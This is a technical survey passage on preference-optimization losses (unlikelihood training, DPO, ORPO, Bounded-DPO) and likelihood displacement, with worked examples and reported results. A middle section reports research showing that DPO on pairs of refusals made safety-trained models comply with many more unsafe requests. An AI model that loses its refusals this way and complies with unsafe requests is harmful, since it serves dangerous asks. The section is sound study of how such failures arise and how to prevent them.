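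At the second word, likelihood training on "hate" also lowers the probability of "love" a little, which doubles the total push on "love" from 0.05 to 0.10. This agrees with the general result Welleck and colleagues derive for a step with one correct and one unwanted token. The push on the unwanted token is $p(1+\alpha)$, where $\alpha p$ comes from the unlikelihood term and $p$ from ordinary likelihood training. They also show that with $\alpha$ = 1, every other token gains probability when the unwanted token's probability is above 0.5. Below 0.5, likelihood training on the correct token outweighs this effect, and the other tokens lose probability.

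DPO's update is simpler at the second word. It raises the logit of "hate" and lowers that of "love" by the same amount, and the effects on all other tokens cancel. CRINGE's update has the same form, but CRINGE has to draw the better word from the model's own predictions, while DPO takes it from the chosen response. This resemblance is mathematical and isn't evidence of influence. It holds only where the two responses first differ. After that the contexts are different, and DPO pushes down "running" after "I love" even though nothing is wrong with the word.

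Another way to avoid penalizing harmless words is to identify the faulty part of a response. *Reasons to Reject?* (2023) proposes *contrastive unlikelihood training*, which uses written judgments that describe the errors in a response. The method compares how the model generates the response with and without the judgment in its input, and uses the difference to locate the inappropriate content. It then applies the unlikelihood loss to that content and ordinary likelihood training to the rest. The paper cites Welleck and colleagues and uses their loss directly in training assistants.

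### What the reference model changes

Unlikelihood training has no reference model, so the chatbot's fluency has to come from likelihood training on good text. DPO has a reference model, but its log-probabilities are constants, so they affect only the weight on each pair's gradient and don't add a separate pull back toward the reference. At any moment, DPO pushes a given pair in the same direction as the naive version does.

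Because DPO measures progress from the reference model, it can give a pair full weight when the model already ranks it correctly, and little weight when the model still ranks it wrongly. Suppose the chosen response starts with a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one with −140. The model already prefers the chosen response by a wide gap, but the margin is zero, so DPO gives the pair its full initial weight. If the figures are reversed, the rejected response starts 40 ahead. Once the margin reaches 30, the weight has fallen to 0.005, less than a tenth of its initial value, although the rejected response is still ahead by 10.

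Pairwise CRINGE, which has no reference model, would largely stop training on the first pair but continue on the second. Which behaviour is better depends on the purpose. DPO is derived from an objective that penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, so it is designed to tolerate some wrongly ranked pairs. This makes it less suitable when the rejected response is a contradiction that the chatbot should never produce.

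### ORPO and the return of 1 − p

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) brought a term with 1 − p back into preference optimization with *ORPO*, short for odds ratio preference optimization. They cite the success of unlikelihood penalties as a motivation, naming the study by Welleck and colleagues and a 2020 paper by Li and colleagues, most likely *Don't Say That!*. They wanted a similar penalty without having to draw up sets of unwanted tokens.

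Their other motivation was an experiment with OPT-350M, a small language model. They trained it only on the chosen responses from Anthropic's preference data, but the probability of the rejected responses rose too. Likelihood training had taught the model the general style of the dialogues, which the rejected responses share. Li and colleagues had faced a similar problem with contradictions.

ORPO adds a penalty to ordinary likelihood training on the chosen response:

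$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{likelihood}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

Here $P$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a response whose tokens all have a probability of 0.3 has a $P$ of 0.3 whatever its length. If $P$ were the probability of the whole response, $1-P$ would be practically equal to 1. The method uses no reference model, and one round of training replaces both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

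The logarithm of the odds splits into two parts:

$$\log \text{odds}(y_l) = \log P(y_l) - \log\big(1-P(y_l)\big)$$

Lowering the first part is likelihood minimization, and lowering the second is unlikelihood applied to the average token probability, so ORPO combines both. For a one-token response, unlikelihood contributes $p$ to the push on the logit and likelihood minimization contributes $1-p$, so the total is 1 at every probability, before the penalty's own weight is applied. As the rejected response becomes less probable, the push from unlikelihood shrinks, but the push from likelihood minimization grows by the same amount.

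The gradient for each response is $\nabla \log P$ divided by $1-P$. This division doubles the gradient at $P$ = 0.5, multiplies it by ten at $P$ = 0.9, and changes it little when $P$ is small. Hong and colleagues write at one point that it amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low, but in their formula it does so when the likelihood is high.

What stops ORPO is a weight on the pair, as in DPO:

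$$\left[1 + \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right]^{-1}$$

This equals 0.5 when the two responses have equal odds. If $P$ is 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one, it is about 0.07. ORPO compares current probabilities, so it gives little weight to a pair that the model ranked correctly from the start. Hong and colleagues set the penalty's weight $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so likelihood training on the chosen response remains the main influence.

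They tested the method with AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, won 48.4% of comparisons after supervised fine-tuning, 50.6% when DPO was added, and 71.8% with ORPO. The small gain from DPO suggests a poorly tuned baseline, and with Llama 2 the same DPO recipe gave outputs that could not be evaluated. Zephyr, a version of Mistral that other developers trained with DPO, is a stronger baseline. It won 90.6% of its comparisons, while two ORPO versions of Mistral won 87.9% and 91.4%, with standard errors of about one point. On the benchmark's harder second version, both ORPO models scored slightly higher than Zephyr. ORPO therefore looks competitive with well-executed DPO and simpler to run. But these comparisons are between whole training recipes, so they don't isolate the effect of the $1-P$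 term.

### Direct comparisons of unlikelihood with DPO

Few experiments have directly compared the real unlikelihood loss with DPO. The two CRINGE papers don't provide this comparison, because the first compared CRINGE with unlikelihood before DPO existed, and the second included DPO but used different tasks and models.

In October 2026, Yoon, Lim and colleagues published *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, in which they asked language models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Even recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, often answered "Madrid". Across eight models, 37% to 71% of the questions that a model had answered correctly in their normal form got the same answer when negated.

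Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma 3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to stop doing this. The model's answer to the normal question served as the negative example for the negated one. The unlikelihood version applied the loss −log(1 − p) to the tokens of that answer. The DPO version used the same answer as the rejected response and took the chosen response from another question of the same type, so "Madrid" might be paired with another capital. A third version used only likelihood training on these borrowed answers. All three had a KL term that kept the answers to normal questions unchanged.

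The training questions came from PopQA, a collection of factual questions, and the table gives results on other PopQA questions. A new answer counts as the right type if, for example, it is a city when the question asks for one. The last column, the product of the first two, is the share of all cases with a new answer of the right type.

| Training | Answer changed | Changed answers of the right type | New answer of the right type |
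|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 58.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 54.0% | 53.9% |
| DPO | 100% | 42.8% | 42.8% |
| Likelihood on borrowed answers | 96.8% | 100% | 96.8% |

Unlikelihood and DPO both stopped the model from repeating itself, but about half of the new answers were of the wrong type. Both left the model worse on the combined measure than it was without training. On five other benchmarks, DPO changed 99.2% of answers, and only 53% of the changed answers were of the right type. Unlikelihood changed 89.4%, and only 58% of those were of the right type. Neither method did much damage to the average score on four general tests, which was 78.0 before training, 78.0 after unlikelihood and 77.4 after DPO.

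Nothing in unlikelihood training showed the model what to say instead of "Madrid", which explains its result. DPO did worse even though it had an example of a suitable answer. Likelihood training on the same borrowed answers always kept the right type, but the model repeated a few answers, and the measure of diversity dropped from 90.9% to 8.0%.

The point at which DPO stops may explain this. The margin is a sum over tokens, and these answers are short. Suppose both answers in a pair are single tokens, and the model initially gives "Madrid" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris" 0.02. If the ratio between them shifts 22,000-fold in favour of "Paris", "Madrid" has practically disappeared. But the margin is only 10, and with $\beta$ = 0.1, the value in this experiment, the weight is still 0.027, more than half its starting value. By then, unlikelihood would have almost stopped pushing "Madrid" down.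 DPO may therefore have kept pushing the two answers apart long after this was necessary. Yoon and colleagues did not test this, and likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of the chosen response during preference training, could also have contributed.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because only DPO had chosen answers. The weights also differed greatly, at 1 for the DPO loss and 0.01 for unlikelihood, and Yoon and colleagues report one setting for each. DPO started from the original model, although Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training on the chosen responses when the pairs come from elsewhere. A fairer test would give both methods the same pairs, add likelihood training on the chosen answer to the unlikelihood version, and tune both weights.

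## What happens to the good response when the rejected one is pushed down

Likelihood displacement can occur while DPO is succeeding by its own measure, because the loss depends only on the margin.

Suppose a model is asked whether it agrees with a statement. The chosen answer is "No", the rejected one is "Never", and the only other possible answer is "Yes". The table shows invented log-probabilities, with the probabilities in brackets, before training and for two possible outcomes of training.

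| Answer | Before | Intended result | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −0.17 (84%) | −0.06 (94%) | −1.32 (27%) |
| Never (rejected) | −2.17 (11%) | −4.06 (2%) | −5.32 (0.5%) |
| Yes | −3.17 (4%) | −3.17 (4%) | −0.32 (73%) |

In the intended result, "No" gains 0.11 and "Never" loses 1.89. With displacement, "No" loses 1.15 and "Never" loses 3.15. In both cases the margin is 2 and, with $\beta$ = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60. But after displacement the model usually answers "Yes", the opposite of the chosen answer. The loss is the same because it has no term for "Yes".

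Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the training data even as the loss falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### Training on one prompt and one token

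Several groups had already seen chosen responses lose probability. They blamed the model's limited capacity, the number of training examples or tokens, or the earlier supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues tested whether this displacement could occur without any of these. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model to give the preferred one-token answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the chosen token's probability before and after its largest fall, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

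| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
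| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The "other forms" differ only in capitalisation or in a space before the word, which makes them separate tokens. The fall from 0.99 to 0.03 is harmless because the model's output is still yes. Displacement is harmful when the chosen and rejected answers mean nearly the same thing. It also occurred without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO, another preference loss. The factors proposed in earlier explanations may make displacement worse, but none of them is necessary for it.

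### Why similar pairs cause displacement

When the chosen and rejected responses are one token each, DPO pushes the chosen token's logit up and the rejected token's logit down by the same amount. If only these two logits changed, the chosen token would always gain probability. But the model computes every logit from the same hidden embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Each token also has its own list, called an unembedding. To get a token's logit, the model takes the inner product of the two lists, multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

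DPO moves the hidden embedding towards the chosen token's unembedding $u_w$ and away from the rejected token's unembedding $u_l$. If the unembeddings stay fixed, the logit of any token $z$ changes in proportion to

$$\langle u_z,\; u_w - u_l \rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. Suppose one direction in this space runs from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1, and that "No" and "Never" differ in no other way. Then "No" minus "Never" is +1, so training moves the hidden embedding towards agreement. For each unit of movement, the logit of "Never" falls by 2, that of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Yes" rises by 1. Two units of movement produce the displacement in the first table. What distinguishes "No" from "Never" here is that "No" is closer to "Yes", and this is the difference that training amplifies.

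Real unembeddings have thousands of entries, but Razin and colleagues often found that the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' unembeddings pointed largely away from the chosen token's. Their theory makes the simplifying assumption that training can adjust the hidden embeddings freely, so they also tested its predictions on ordinary preference data.

For longer responses, the theory leads to a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

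$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score predicts more displacement. Two identical responses score zero, and the score is negative when the rejected response's embeddings have little in common with the chosen one's.

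Razin and colleagues computed the score for pairs in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and trained models on sets of 512 pairs that differed in score. On UltraFeedback, ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by severity of displacement. In low-scoring sets, the chosen responses became more probable. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement, although Pal and colleagues had proposed it as a cause.

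The raw score partly measures length. Inner products between hidden embeddings are nearly always positive, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the sum. Pairs with high scores often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one.

### Refusal training that made models refuse less

The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench collection. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals were preferred over non-refusals. If both responses had the same label, a reward model picked the better one. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

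After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on other prompts. The data did not reward trading safety for helpfulness, since no pair preferred a non-refusal to a refusal. Two refusals are similar to each other, as "No" and "Never" are, and pushing one below the other moved probability to answers that complied with the request. Training only on pairs of non-refusals also made the models refuse less.

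The proposed remedy is to discard pairs with high length-corrected CHES scores. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rates more than keeping all pairs and adding likelihood training on the chosen response, although that method also prevented the fall. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

This is good evidence that similar pairs caused the damage, but the filter is wasteful in practice because it discards at least 85% of the data. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have low scores, so the judge's labels could also have identified many of the same pairs. The score should be more useful where no such labels exist. Razin and colleagues also point out that DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, so displacement is probably often benign in that setting.

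### Where the removed probability goes

It is harder to find out what has become more probable when responses are long, because there are so many possible responses. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including rewordings of the chosen and rejected responses. All of these became less probable during DPO.

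The probability went to the tokens that the model already favoured, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. At each position in the chosen response, they recorded the log-probability of the model's top choice for the next token. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data).

As the gradient calculation for likelihood minimization showed, pushing down one token in a softmax raises the logits of the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the most probable token gains most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%. One large step of likelihood minimization on the last token, with a learning rate of 1 on the logits, changes these to 68.3%, 25.3%, 6.2% and 0.2%. The unwanted token loses only 0.8 percentage points, but the top token gains 8.3, mostly from the second and third tokens, which nobody had marked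 as bad. An unlikelihood step at the same learning rate would have raised the top token by only 0.1 points, because the unwanted token was already improbable.

This example leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. Ren and Sutherland prove the effect for a simple classifier and acknowledge that it is more complicated when both pushes act on whole responses, but they measured a similar effect in practice. Squeezing may do little harm when the model's top choices are good, but when they are bad, it makes them even more likely. They suggest that this could be why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

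Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO. The rejected responses are then no longer improbable when DPO pushes them down, so less probability is squeezed into the top choice. Before DPO, this model won about 47% of comparisons with a normally trained one. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. After six epochs, the figures were 67% and 54%. The change helped under both judges, but by different amounts.

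Pushing down an improbable response can't fully explain displacement. In the refusal experiment, the models had written the rejected responses themselves, so those responses probably weren't especially improbable, yet the chosen refusals still lost probability. The similarity between the chosen and rejected responses explains that result better.

### Bounding the rejected response's influence

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, change the loss instead of the data. They point out that DPO's loss can approach its minimum if the rejected response's probability goes to zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of its current probability and its probability under the reference model:

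$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.5, this mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability, so suppressing the rejected response can add at most log 2, or about 0.69, to the margin. With $\beta$ = 0.1, reducing the rejected response's probability to zero lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.66, and any further improvement has to come from the chosen response.

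Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. The proof assumes a single preference pair and a loss that falls at every step. When thousands of pairs train the same weights, the average loss can fall while the probabilities of some chosen responses drop below this limit.

The push on the rejected response also fades in Bounded-DPO. Ignoring the weight on the pair, at $\lambda$ = 0.5 the push starts at half its strength in DPO and drops below 1% of that strength once the response's log-probability has fallen by 5. Unlikelihood also stops pushing when its target is improbable, but Bounded-DPO measures improbability relative to the reference model. Cho and colleagues do not cite the unlikelihood papers, so this is only a resemblance.

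The method was compared with two other remedies on Qwen2.5 models. DPO-Positive (DPOP), proposed by Pal and colleagues in 2024, adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less probable than under the reference model. The other combines DPO with likelihood training on the chosen response. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions, and GSM8K contains school math problems.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
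|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest each time, but by small margins. IFEval has 541 instructions, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about two points, and each figure comes from a single run. The evidence on training behaviour is clearer. In a separate run on a small part of UltraFeedback, DPO lowered the log-probability of both responses, while the other three methods raised that of the chosen response. When the likelihood term had a weight of 1, the chosen response's probability moved towards 100% and the model drifted far from the reference model.

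### Contradictions as a risky kind of pair

Contradictions often share most of their words with consistent replies. "I love running" and "I hate running" have the same hidden embeddings until the second word, so a preference pair made from them may cause displacement. But shared words are weak evidence of this, because edit distance was a poor predictor of displacement. In the single-token tests, choosing "Yes" over "No" moved probability to other forms of "yes", so a pair with one consistent and one contradictory reply may also be fairly safe. A pair of two contradictory replies, such as "I like running" chosen over "I love running" when the speaker hates running, could be more dangerous.

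The experiments by Li and colleagues may show this problem, although they used unlikelihood training rather than preference pairs. In the two-utterance test, the perplexity of replies that restated a fact from the context rose from 17.5 to 26.6. A ten-token reply would therefore lose about 4.2 in log-probability, making it about 66 times less probable. A contradiction of the same length would lose about 30. A loss based only on the difference between the two would show a clear improvement, even though both became less probable. The perplexity of entailing replies taken from the same conversation as the context rose only from 8.5 to 9.1.

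In the full-dialogue test, good replies became more probable, and the log-probability of contradictions fell by about 0.6 per token, compared with 3.0 in the two-utterance test. This would fit displacement, since good replies became less probable only in the test where bad ones fell the most. But the tests also differ in context and labels, and without a likelihood-only control, the experiment can't show why the results diverged.

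### Likelihood terms and masked tokens

Unlike DPO, the dialogue losses in unlikelihood training and CRINGE kept a likelihood term on good text as a safeguard, so the loss rose when good replies became less probable.

Several later recipes added a likelihood term on the chosen response. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training Llama 3 in six rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Meta gave the term a weight of 0.2 and added it partly to keep the chosen response's log-probability from falling. Cho and colleagues also cite Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B technical report for this kind of term.

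For the likelihood term, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* cites a 2024 paper on reasoning by Richard Yuanzhe Pang and colleagues, including Kyunghyun Cho and Jason Weston, who also co-wrote the original unlikelihood paper. The shared authors link the two papers, but this does not show that the term came from dialogue research, since likelihood training on good responses was already standard and would have been an obvious thing to try.

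The strength of such a term depends on whether it sums or averages over the tokens of a response, which Meta's description doesn't specify. With $\beta$ = 0.1, as in Llama 3, DPO's weight on a pair starts at 0.05. If the likelihood term sums, its weight of 0.2 makes it four times as strong as DPO's initial push on the chosen response. If it averages, it is about 1/70 as strong as that push for a response of 284 tokens, the average length in Meta's preference data. As the margin grows, DPO's push weakens but the likelihood term's weight stays the same. For this reason, Cho and colleagues warn that a weight large enough to prevent displacement can let likelihood training dominate.

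Meta also masked the special formatting tokens that show where a message comes from and where it ends, meaning it left them out of the DPO loss. Meta observed that including them could make the model repeat itself at the end of a response or stop abruptly. It hypothesized that this happens because DPO tries to raise and lower the probability of the same tokens at once. The two pushes cancel on an identical opening word, but not on an end marker, because it comes after the responses have diverged. Training then discourages the model from stopping after the rejected response, although every response has to end.

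Meta also discarded pairs with similar responses and ran DPO only on pairs where annotators had rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". This fits the later advice from Razin and colleagues to train on clearly different responses, but Meta relied on human judgement instead of hidden embeddings. Meta gives no figures for how much the likelihood term, the masking or the filtering contributed.

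### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still treat displacement as an open problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) calls it a critical issue and links it to pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to the downward push on rejected responses and changes the optimizer to counteract it. That paper uses "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" interchangeably, though the first term describes where probability goes and the second means only that the chosen response has lost some.

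Several methods change the loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the rejected response's contribution, which is also the aim of Bounded-DPO. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term intended to keep the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses constant, so that less probability can shift to other responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence used to derive DPO with other measures of distance from the reference model. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (ICML 2026) penalises the reference model's greedy-decoded response as long as the policy ranks the pair wrongly. This targets the kind of response that gained probability in Ren and Sutherland's experiments.

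Researchers disagree about filtering. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs and proposes MixDPO, which uses curriculum learning to schedule training examples according to difficulty. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, MixDPO outperformed both DPOP and DPO with a likelihood term. If the result holds more widely, discarding 85% or more of the data is an unnecessarily wasteful way to prevent displacement.

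These papers propose research methods and do not show what companies now use to train their assistants. The problem may not be confined to DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Yi Ren's doctoral thesis, extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains on the model's own responses. It also proposes a score for identifying harmful tokens before each update.

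## Bad responses written by people and rejected responses sampled from models

The effect of a rejected response depends partly on how closely it resembles the chosen one, and may also depend on where it came from. In dialogue research, people often wrote the bad replies, as in DECODE. In preference data, both responses usually come from a language model, often the one being trained.

### Hand-written insults and overused replies

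*Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* used both bad responses written by people and responses sampled from models. To keep chatbots from producing malicious replies, He and Glass wrote two lists of about 500 sentences each, one for training and one for testing. The chatbots almost never produced these sentences with greedy decoding, so the danger was that random sampling would produce them. For each sentence, a search algorithm looked for an input that would make the chatbot likely to reply with it. The sentence counted as a hit if the input made its words at least as probable as those of an average human reply.

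People had written the insults on the training list, but only hits became negative examples, and which insults were hits depended on the model. For a chatbot trained on Ubuntu technical-support chats, about 82 sentences, or 16.4% of the list, were hits at the start.

He and Glass then lowered log p of each hit directly. The DPO paper used this method, likelihood minimization, as a baseline, and it produced nonsense. He and Glass, however, stopped the updates once the sentence was no longer a hit, and paired each update with a step of likelihood training on an ordinary reply. Common words in the insults still became less probable in normal conversation, so the researchers exempted seven tokens, including "you", "I" and the end marker. In "I hate you", the updates then lowered only the probability of "hate".

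The table shows the share of items in the test list that were hits. The larger training list adds 2,000 machine-made paraphrases to the original 500 sentences.

| Training conversations | Before | After, 500 sentences | After, 2,500 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu technical support | 12.6% | 2% | 0% |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 27.6% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| OpenSubtitles film dialogue | 36.6% | 12.2% | 6% |

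No test sentence appeared in the training list, but many closely resembled sentences that did. For example, "you are stupid" was in one list and "you are so stupid" was in the other. The results therefore show that the training carried over to rewordings, but not whether it would carry over to new kinds of malice.

The negative examples of overused replies came from the chatbot's own output, not from a list written by people. The chatbot answered the inputs in its training data, and any reply that made up more than a set share of its recent output became a negative example. On Switchboard, the most common reply made up 37.4% of the chatbot's answers to test inputs. Negative training with a threshold of 1% reduced this to 9.8%, close to the 10.0% in human replies, while perplexity rose from 42.8 to 44.3. In a comparison of 300 replies, raters preferred the retrained Switchboard chatbot in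 36.4% of cases and the original in 18.3%. A person could not easily have written these negative examples in advance, because a stock phrase is a fault only if the model overuses it.

### Irrelevant replies that share words with the context

Dialogue researchers also needed bad replies to train evaluation metrics, models that predict whether a reply fits a conversation. Most used replies drawn at random from other conversations. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) considered these too easy to reject, so they had annotators write harder ones for *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*. Their dataset, DailyDialog++, has five of these harder replies for each of 11,429 contexts, or about 57,000.

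The annotators wrote replies that used words from the context, or related words, but made no sense as responses to it. After a conversation about doing 30 push-ups a minute, one wrote, "Push up the window and look out for a minute". Two other annotators checked each reply, and another person made a final check.

The table shows how accurately DEB separated good replies from one kind of bad reply at a time. DEB is a metric that Sai and colleagues built on the language model BERT and pretrained on 727 million Reddit exchanges.

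| Bad replies in training | Accuracy against random replies | Accuracy against hand-written replies |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.29% | 66.75% |
| Hand-written | 86.24% | 82.04% |
| Both | 88.67% | 92.65% |

Training on random replies prepared DEB poorly for the hand-written ones, and the reverse could also happen. An older metric scored 74.67% against random replies after training on them, but only 60.49% after training on hand-written replies alone. A model that had learned what makes a reply relevant should have rejected the random replies easily, so this metric had probably learned something narrower about the annotators' writing. It may have relied on length, for example, since the hand-written bad replies averaged 13.8 words and the good ones 10.1.

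### Contradictions from people and from chatbots

People had written all the difficult replies in the DailyDialog++ tests. In *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) tested whether a detector trained on contradictions written by people can recognize those that chatbots produce. They collected replies from eight systems, including several versions of BlenderBot and ChatGPT. The contexts ended in follow-up questions about something the speaker had said earlier, which the researchers expected to elicit contradictions. Three annotators judged each reply, which counted as contradictory if at least two saw a contradiction and as consistent only if all three saw none. This gave 10,503 contradictory replies and 17,271 consistent ones.

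The chatbots' contradictions differed from the human-written ones in DECODE. Some chatbot replies contradicted themselves. For example, one reply contained the claims that the speaker had been to a place before and that the place was in a country the speaker had never visited. For seven of the eight systems, at least four of 50 sampled contradictory replies had this fault, compared with none of 200 from DECODE. The chatbots' contradictions were also less clear. When at least one annotator saw a contradiction, the other two agreed 78.4% of the time for human-written replies and 30.4% for generated ones.

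Sato and colleagues trained two detectors of the same design, one on DECODE and one on the generated replies, each on 8,023 contradictory and 8,023 consistent examples. When they tested the second detector on one system's replies, they excluded that system's replies from its training data. Half the replies in every test were contradictory, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Test replies | Detector trained on DECODE | Detector trained on generated replies |
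|---|---|---|
| Written by people, from DECODE | 95.2% | 84.2% |
| From the eight systems, average | 59.4% | 74.9% |
| From the eight systems, lowest to highest | 54.0% to 65.5% | 69.0% to 80.0% |
| From DECODE's chatbot conversations | 74.9% | 78.7% |

Both detectors were more accurate on the human-written replies than on those from the eight systems. The gap was about 36 points for the DECODE detector and about 9 for the other, which was more accurate on every set of chatbot replies. On BlenderBot 2, the DECODE detector's accuracy was 54.0%, hardly better than guessing. The other detector was also more accurate on questions from two other dialogue collections, so it had not just learned the topics of its training conversations.

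Part of the difference may come from the labels rather than from who wrote the replies. DECODE's human-written test set contains only contradictions on which all three checkers agreed, whereas a generated reply needed only two votes to be labeled a contradiction. The training data for a detector trained on the generated replies therefore included doubtful cases. Of the contradictions that only this detector caught, 51.3% had just two votes, compared with 43.3% of those that both detectors caught.

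The last row of the table is also less decisive than it looks, because Nie and colleagues had reported 84.69% on those chatbot conversations for their own DECODE detector, higher than either figure in that row. They trained it on more data and had it compare each reply with every earlier line by the same speaker. Sato and colleagues report that their detector still beat one trained on all of DECODE, but the two papers' results on this test are hard to reconcile.

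These findings add to the doubts about CRINGE's results on contradictions, which also relied on a classifier trained on DECODE. If that classifier recognised generated contradictions as poorly as the DECODE detector did here, it would have missed many of those the chatbot still produced.

A model can also write contradictions on request. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, had ChatGPT write 6,130 contradictory dialogues with explanations, because they thought people would struggle to produce varied and convincing ones. Fine-tuning the language model Mistral-7B on this data raised its accuracy at detecting contradictions from 63.8% to 97.4%. But the dialogues without contradictions came from two older datasets, so a detector could score well by recognising ChatGPT's style. The contradictions are also deliberate, like those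 in DECODE, and may not resemble ChatGPT's unintended ones. *DRE* (2025) similarly used GPT-4 to write irrelevant replies, like those in DailyDialog++, for datasets that lacked them.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs

Even when both responses in a pair come from a model, they may not resemble what the model in training would write. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found, in a check on 2,000 prompts, that the models generally gave their own responses a higher probability than the ones supplied with a preference dataset. Off-policy pairs can therefore train a model on responses it would rarely produce.

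Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when it matters whether responses come from the current policy. In one experiment, the true reward was highest for the shortest possible response, which the starting model seldom gave. In another, it was highest for responses of average length, which the model gave often. Each PPO update used 64 responses, but they varied how many responses they sampled before updating the policy. When they sampled 64, every update used responses from the current policy, but when they sampled 256, the last of the four updates used responses from a policy three updates old.

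Fresher responses helped when the starting model rarely produced the best responses and made little difference when it produced them often. In the short-response task, on-policy DPO also learned faster than offline DPO and reached a better result. A reward model labeled the new responses in these experiments, so the advantage did not depend on collecting more human judgements. A response that is three updates old is still much closer to the current policy than a hand-written reply would be. The PPO result is therefore a reason to expect a problem with hand-written replies, but it does not measure the size of that problem.

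Lowering the probability of bad responses helped in much the same situations. Tajwar and colleagues took a method that learned only from good responses and added a term to make bad ones less likely. On a small test problem, the method then did about as well as IPO. They compare the term to unlikelihood training and cite Welleck and colleagues, another documented link from that work to preference optimization.

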